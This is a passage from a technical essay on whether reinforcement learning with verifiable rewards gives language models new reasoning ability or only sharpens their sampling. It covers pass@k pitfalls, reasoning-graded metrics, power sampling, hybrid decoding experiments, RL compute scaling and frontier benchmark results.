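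Contamination also affects the evidence for sharpening. Given many attempts, a base model that has memorised some answers may solve more problems than it could by reasoning, which would make RLVR appear to add less. The crossing curves that Yue and colleagues found on AIME 2024 are open to this objection. The objection is weaker for their Minerva result, because the Qwen models that Wu and colleagues tested could complete the text of almost none of its problems.

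A sound experiment now starts with a well-measured baseline, which means trying several prompts on the model before reinforcement learning and using the same answer extraction, length limit and number of attempts before and after. Regrading the saved responses with a more lenient extractor shows how much of the gain comes from formatting. Training for the same number of steps with random rewards, and with rewards for format alone, shows how much of the gain requires a reward that depends on correctness.

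The test should include problems written after the model's training data was collected or generated for the experiment, and the results should hold in at least one model family besides Qwen. Researchers should also train with several seeds and report the average as well as the best run. Chandak and colleagues ask them to release model weights and individual responses so that others can regrade the results.

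Some studies already meet much of this standard, including Zhang's experiment on leaky test suites. Zhang registered the criteria for a successful replication, and named which of two further model families would decide whether it had succeeded, before the data for either family existed.

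## How to tell new ability from better sampling

Good baselines and uncontaminated test problems still don't settle whether RLVR creates new ability, because researchers also disagree about what pass@k measures. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models caught up with trained ones when both had enough attempts, which they took as a sign that training had added no new reasoning. That conclusion needs three assumptions:

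1. If at least one of k responses has the right answer, the model can solve the problem.
2. If all k responses fail, the problem is beyond the model.
3. If training had taught the model anything new, it would solve more problems than the base model at large k.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer matcher marks a lucky guess correct just as it does a real solution, and a lucky guess becomes more likely as k, the number of attempts, grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random is right once in 1,000 attempts on average. Its pass@k is 1 − 0.999^k, or 12% at 128 attempts, 23% at 256 and 64% at 1,024, the number of attempts Yue and colleagues used on AIME 2024. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) notes that guessing creates an artificial floor once k approaches 1/p, where p is the chance that one guess is right. Flawed reasoning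 can do better than a random pick, since it often narrows down the answer. If it reaches the right number 1% of the time, pass@256 is 92%.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose Cover@τ in *Beyond Pass@k*. It counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the model's responses are correct. With τ at 5%, random guessing on AIME scores almost nothing, but so does a base model that reasons its way to the answer once in 100 attempts. The dispute is about such rare solutions. Cover@τ is therefore a good measure of reliability, which both sides agree RLVR improves.

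To account for guessing, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME 2024 problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally guess. The pass@k curves on the remaining 18 of 30 problems looked much the same as before. Guessing also can't explain why their curves crossed in programming.

### Grading the reasoning as well

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It uses the same formula as pass@k but counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. Suppose 40 of 1,024 responses have the right answer, but only three of those also have correct reasoning. Pass@128 is then above 99%, while CoT-Pass@128 is 33%.

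DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, graded the reasoning. It checked each solution for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps, then returned yes or no. The researchers ran it three times per solution and calculated the results under three rules, which accepted the reasoning if any, most or all of the verdicts were yes.

On ordinary pass@k, the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, again caught up with the DAPO model trained from it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected. On an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and put its centre in two different places, but still got the correct answer, 480.

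The trained model did not have this lead on every benchmark. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could reach most answers through correct reasoning when given enough attempts, and on Minerva training brought no improvement. RLVR also did not clearly widen coverage in mathematics for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. In programming, however, two models trained from that distilled model solved more LiveCodeBench problems than it did, even at 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on the same benchmark with other models. Guessing may therefore explain much of the crossing on AIME, but it can't explain why the programming results differ.

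Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. Individual lucky guesses earn rewards, but flawed reasoning loses ground on average whenever α is greater than β. The pressure stops once every response in a group has the right answer. When Wen and colleagues reran DAPO's training, about 30% of the right answers to a typical fully learned problem still came with flawed reasoning. This derivation doesn't favour either side, because it describes how training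 reinforces correct reasoning that the model already samples.

### How far to trust the grader

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their grader makes mistakes. At large k, wrongful rejections hurt the base model more than the trained one. If the grader rejects 20% of sound solutions, a base model with one sound solution among 1,024 responses loses credit for the problem a fifth of the time, while a trained model with 100 practically never does. Wrongful acceptances help the base model, since the grader has to accept only one flawed solution for it to get credit. Running the grader three times reduces both kinds of error only if its mistakes vary between runs, and one model probably repeats many of its mistakes. The researchers also read cases where the base model had a few right answers but no accepted reasoning, which is where a wrongful rejection would matter most, and agreed with the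 grader's objections.

Yue and colleagues instead had people check the reasoning, and found that the base model produced at least one valid chain for five of six hard AIME problems. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the manual check covered a handful of problems from the set without easy guesses, while Wen and colleagues graded full benchmarks. The manual check also concerned a 7-billion-parameter model trained on easier problems.

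The manual and automated checks also used different standards. Yue and colleagues accepted the solution about residents' belongings in which two arithmetic mistakes cancel out, although each is a calculation error under the grader's instructions. They set aside another solution as ambiguous because it skipped steps, which is a fault under those instructions. A strict standard may penalise base models for writing briefly as well as for reasoning badly. The manual check shows that base models can sometimes reason through hard problems, but the automated check shows that pass@k overstates how many they solve this way.

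### How many failures count as inability

Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@256 is 1 − 0.9999^256, or about 2.5%, so a test with 256 attempts will almost always find no correct solution. If training raises the success rate to one in two, it has "sharpened" the model, because the base model could already produce the solution. It has also made the solution usable, because nobody would have sampled the base model thousands of times to find it. Both descriptions are accurate, and no further measurement of this problem could decide between them.

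The choice of k is partly a convention. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would form a correct solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* calls a problem out of reach if the base model's pass@256 is 40% or less, but adds that such thresholds are not fundamental. A pass@256 of 40% corresponds to about one success in 500 attempts, so a problem the model solves once in 600 attempts is out of reach and one it solves once in 400 is not.

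The number of responses sampled in training is a less arbitrary standard. In their controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 128 problems at each of 450 steps, or about 230 responses for each of the 2,000 training problems. If the success rate on a problem stays at one in 10,000, there is only a 2% chance that training ever rewards a correct response to it. If the trained model ends up solving that problem half the time, most of the improvement must have come from training on other problems. Reweighting the responses to each problem separately can't explain this transfer, which is closer to what Yuan and colleagues mean by a new skill.

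### Sharpening without training

The sharpening view can also be tested in a way that doesn't depend on k. If RLVR mainly concentrates probability on responses the base model already favours, a better way of sampling from the base model should give the same gain without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which aims to draw each whole response with a probability proportional to p^α. Here p is the response's probability under the base model, and α is usually 4. With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

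Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it acts on one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start with step A, which has a single continuation, or with step B, which has two. The full response through A has a probability of 0.4, and the two through B have 0.3 each. At the matching temperature of 1/4, A has a weight of 0.4^4 and B has a weight of 0.6^4, so the model chooses B 84% of the time. Under power sampling, A has the same weight but B has a weight of 0.3^4 + 0.3^4, so the model chooses A 61% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a step that leads to one highly probable solution over a step that leads to several less probable ones.

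Computing these probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate them through repeated revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version using a standard statistical rule that tends to favor the one more probable under the base model. After ten revisions, the model adds another block. On MATH-500 the process generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but it needs no verifier and no training data.

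The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science.

| Method | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO on mathematics problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, but low temperature alone achieved 67%. The lead on HumanEval is weak evidence about reinforcement learning for programming, because the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. Karan and Du's most striking result, a 60-point lead on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is also partly due to a poor training run, in which GRPO lowered the model's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4% and barely changed its MATH-500 score. Power sampling preserved variety, since its pass@k on MATH-500 matched the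 base model's at large k. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, later obtained similar accuracy up to 12.6 times faster by revising mainly where the model is uncertain. Neither study tested AIME.

### The retest

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with newer models and harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and allowed every method up to 8,192 tokens per response. "Greedy" in the table means always choosing the most probable next token.

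| Benchmark and base model | Greedy (%) | Ordinary sampling (%) | Power sampling (%) | After RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
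| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling gained 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling, which is 18–27% of the gain from RLVR. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. These results differ from Karan and Du's original study partly because Zhang and colleagues' baseline already used a temperature of 0.6. In Karan and Du's own results, power sampling beat low-temperature sampling on MATH-500 by only 3 to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues also cite later work in which picking the best of several samples recovered most of power sampling's gains.

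Power sampling may have failed on AIME partly because the approximation failed. It raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The longer limit also meant blocks of up to 512 tokens instead of 192. Each block still got ten revisions, although Karan and Du note that larger blocks need more.

Even a perfect comparison with power sampling would test only one meaning of sharpening. Power sampling makes a correct but unusual solution less likely because it favours responses with high probability under the base model. RLVR makes that solution more likely because the verifier accepts it. The retest is evidence that favouring probable responses doesn't by itself explain the gain on hard problems, but RLVR could still be reweighting the base model's solutions by correctness.

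### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

Zhang and colleagues next examined where in a response the gain arises. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RLVR raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers built a hybrid in which the base and trained models both predict the next token from the same text. When the models' most probable tokens match, the hybrid samples from the base model. When they differ, at about 4% of positions, it uses the trained model's token.

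| Method | Pass@1 (%) | Share of the RLVR gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7 | 51% |
| Hybrid | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 100% |

The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. Its responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's and almost twice as long as the base model's. The 4% therefore amounts to about 250 tokens in an average response, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. So most of the reasoning text can come from the base model, but only with frequent guidance.

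The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", and every response from the hybrid began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain, so a small change to the prompt could have produced part of the apparent benefit of training. The 35% figure is rough, because starting with "Alright, I" recovered only 17% and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs.

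Later choices mattered more. With the same opening, the trained model's tokens added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's own top tokens where the two models disagreed added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's choices rather than from avoiding random draws.

Some of those choices look like reflection. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at certain points, such as before a heading that followed a formula, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. When they instead inserted the word whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. In successful hybrid responses to problems the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes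 of wording, and only 2.1% involved opening or pause words.

Pausing helps when there is something to check. In one successful response, the trained model's "Wait" came just after a total and led to a check for double counting. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that training teaches a model when to use habits it already has. However, the experiment didn't isolate timing, because the hybrid also borrowed many tokens unrelated to reflection.

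### What equal coverage can hide

The hybrid also provides a test of the assumption that any new ability would raise the trained model's own pass@k. In a separate run with 256 or more responses per problem, the base and trained models tied at 256 attempts, but the hybrid solved more problems than either.

| Qwen3-4B on AIME | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
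| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The trained model's choices improved coverage when the base model supplied most of the text, even though training seems to have added nothing when judged by pass@256 alone. The benefit wasn't the same when each response came entirely from one model. A mixture that used the trained model for 92% of responses and the base model for the rest reached only 61.5%. A plausible explanation is that training improved the model's decisions but reduced its variety, and the two effects cancelled out in its pass@256.

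The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically clear (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but the interval for its lead over the base model includes zero (−0.3 to 10.7). Each method also gets the same number of attempts, although the hybrid runs two models for every token.

Guessing is another concern because Zhang and colleagues checked only final answers. In 16 attempts per problem, the hybrid gave an average of 8.8 different answers and the trained model gave 8.0, so luck may explain some of the hybrid's extra successes over the trained model. Luck is less likely to explain the hybrid's lead over the base model, which gave 9.4 different answers. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RLVR created reasoning the base model could never produce.

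### What a decisive test would need

Researchers on both sides would first have to agree on a success rate below which they would call a problem unsolvable in practice. If they chose one in 10,000, the base model would have to fail about 30,000 times in a row before they could be 95% confident that its true rate was lower. At the average length of Qwen3-4B's responses to AIME problems, those attempts would take nearly 100 million tokens per problem, so the test could include only a few carefully chosen problems.

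Those problems should be new, and their answers should be practically impossible to guess. Formal proofs would work well because no separate grader has to judge the reasoning. For ordinary mathematics, people could check the reasoning behind every right answer from the base model, without knowing which model wrote it. The base model should also have every advantage that doesn't require training, including openings such as "Alright".

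If the trained model solved many problems that the base model had failed in all 30,000 attempts, and did so in several training runs, better sampling would no longer usefully describe the change. If the base model instead solved nearly all the problems within 30,000 attempts, that would be much stronger evidence for the sharpening view than pass@256 results.

Researchers should also save every response from training. They could then see whether a new method first appeared as a rare success that training reinforced, or developed from methods the model had practised separately on other problems.

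## Whether findings from small models hold at the frontier

Most experiments on what RLVR adds use open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and train them for a few hundred steps on competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters and trained for 10,400 steps, and later frontier models have used far more RL compute. Small experiments could understate or overstate what RLVR adds at that scale. A larger base model samples rare solutions more often, which gives RLVR more to reinforce, but it also solves more problems before RLVR training, which leaves less room for pass@k to rise. Short runs on mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily, may also fail to show abilities that would appear with longer training or in other subjects.

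### How returns grow with compute

The largest open study of this question is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one processor), including a single run of 100,000 on a model with 8 billion parameters. They tracked average accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, and fitted it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

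R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the starting accuracy, and R_C is the accuracy after C GPU-hours. A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

For the longest run, A was 0.645, B was 1.70 and C_mid was 10,909. On this curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. When they fitted a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, to the same data, the predicted accuracy eventually reached 100%.

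Some changes to the training recipe moved the ceiling:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the model's final layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Response limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Batches of 2,048 responses instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, instead of the 8-billion-parameter one | 0.610 | 0.710 |

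Replacing DAPO's objective with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling. Other choices, including length penalties and how the objective averages over tokens, mostly affected speed. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, made little difference.

These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best options and then reversed them one at a time, most runs reached nearly the same ceiling, and even the precision change hardly mattered on the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers are also inconsistent about whether to alternate between generating responses and updating the model or do both continuously. In the abstract they list this choice among those that mainly affect speed, but in an appendix they write that it changes the ceiling.

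Small experiments can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong method. For example, smaller batches looked better early in training, but larger ones later overtook them. The main limitation is that A, the ceiling on average accuracy, measures reliability, so a smooth rise towards 0.645 doesn't settle whether RL gives models new abilities. The models had also trained on written reasoning before RL began.

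### Larger sweeps and newer models

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to make it practical to vary both pretraining and RL. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on possible continuations of play, and ran GRPO on puzzles with known solutions. As the total budget grew, the best share to devote to RL rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

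RL raised pass@1 at every model size tested. Pass@16 improved for the smallest models but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones. On easy puzzles, training raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

Models with longer pretraining improved faster during RL, and the same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. If the pattern continues at larger scales, frontier models should gain more from each tenfold increase in RL compute than small models do. That is a long extrapolation. The pattern also concerns pass@1, so it doesn't predict whether coverage will grow.

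*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage with up to 1,024 attempts on 12- and 14-billion-parameter models. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a ReasoningGym task that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change in coverage on CodeContests, a programming benchmark. So results from competition mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, even at the same model size.

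They also compared the strategies in the Qwen model's solutions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Sixteen responses are too few to show that these strategies are new, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of samples that size.

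RL performance may not always scale smoothly. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents in two video games and could predict performance at up to 100 times the compute. But in one game the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment. Their agents weren't language models, so this is only a general warning.

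### One bit per response

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that RL uses compute very inefficiently. He estimates that models have 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of RL than per hour of pretraining. Every token of pretraining text gives the model something to learn, but in RLVR the model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a single pass or fail.

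If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in that result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward carries the most information on average, one bit, when the success rate is 50%. At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.64 bits because it is rare, but 99 in 100 results are failures, which carry 0.0145 bits each. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.08 bits per response, or 0.000008 bits per token for a response of 10,000 tokens.

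Developers can reduce the problem by choosing tasks that the model solves about half the time, which yield 12 times as much information per response as tasks it solves 1% of the time. Partial credit can also carry more than one bit. Neither remedy helps much if tasks keep getting longer. An agent that writes a million tokens before a test passes or fails still receives at most one bit from the result.

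Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful they are. Much of the information in ordinary text concerns names, facts and choices of wording that don't help with a mathematics problem, while the reward concerns what the developers want to improve. The accuracy rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, yet its AIME score rose fivefold. Evidently, a small amount of information can change a model a lot if pretraining has already supplied most of what it needs. This fits the sharpening view, but learning to combine existing skills may also take little information.

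A constant inefficiency in RL would raise the compute needed for each gain, but it wouldn't make returns diminish faster. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount of information, performance would still rise just as steeply with each tenfold increase in compute. Returns would diminish faster only if the information learned per unit of compute kept falling, which could happen as responses grow longer.

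### How much compute goes to RL

Companies disclose little about the share of compute they spend on RL. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. The OpenAI and xAI figures compare one model with the next, so we can't use them to work out the share of either model's training compute that went to RL.

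RL's starting share of compute affects how long such increases can continue. For a model like R1-Zero, a tenfold increase in RL compute would bring it to 37.5% of pretraining compute and raise total training compute by about a third. Another tenfold increase would bring RL to 3.75 times pretraining compute and multiply the total by about 3.5.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that RL produced impressive gains because it started from a low base, and that further increases will soon be impractical. He estimates from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute (the compute a model uses to produce its answers). He therefore expects most future gains from this kind of training to require longer and more expensive reasoning.

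*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from the research organisation Epoch AI, objects that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast and that there is little data on RL scaling. The shortage of data is a serious problem for Ord's ratio, which he derived from one company's models. The curves from Khatri and colleagues can't supply the missing evidence because they hold the model and the training problems fixed, while companies improve both.

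### When progress sped up

If RL made a large difference at the frontier, progress should have accelerated when companies adopted it. Epoch AI looked for this acceleration in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

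Epoch AI claims only that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on RL. The estimated change came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. But the non-reasoning models are a poor control group, because companies may have used their strongest base models and best data for reasoning models.

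Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, produces 10 to 20 times as much output with extended thinking. This is one reason Epoch AI finds it difficult to separate the effect of the training from the effect of thinking for longer.

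### Frontier results and their causes

Two companies have published curves from their own RL runs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rising steadily with the logarithm of RL steps, and accuracy also improving on tasks outside the training set. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that diversity was preserved, because the base models Yue and colleagues tested often overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

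Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that was pretrained without synthetic data (text written by language models) and had seen no reasoning traces before RL, so it didn't learn to reason by imitating a stronger model. Its scores on AIME 2025 and on hard programming problems rose over thousands of steps. During that period, however, Microsoft AI switched to newer base models, raised the response limit from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and fine-tuned base models on responses from earlier RL runs before continuing. The gains therefore combine the effects of RL with those of better pretraining and longer answers.

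Attribution is harder still when only the finished model is available. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, disproving one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models solved none.

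Nobody had published a solution to any of the problems by August 2026, so Astra couldn't have memorised one, and the proof checker rules out lucky guesses. All five models had the same tools, including a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so the tools alone don't explain Astra's lead. Astra may differ from GPT-5.6 Sol in its pretraining, its synthetic data, the amount and kind of RL, and how well it uses a long attempt, but we can't tell from the score which of these differences explain the lead.

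Inference compute also matters. Astra solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and varied agent software. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, while the benchmark run cost about $20,000. Astra solved one of the original two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so it had become reliable on both. It is unknown whether its base model could ever have solved them.

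Running the base model on the same problems would be a direct test, but ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 failed attempts per problem, which would cost $9 million at $300 each. A base model might also fail because it can't operate the tools. It would be cheaper to compare saved versions of one model from different points in its RL run, giving each the same tools and budget. Only OpenAI could do this for Astra, and later models may not provide a clean comparison because their training data may include solutions to the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026, many from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.
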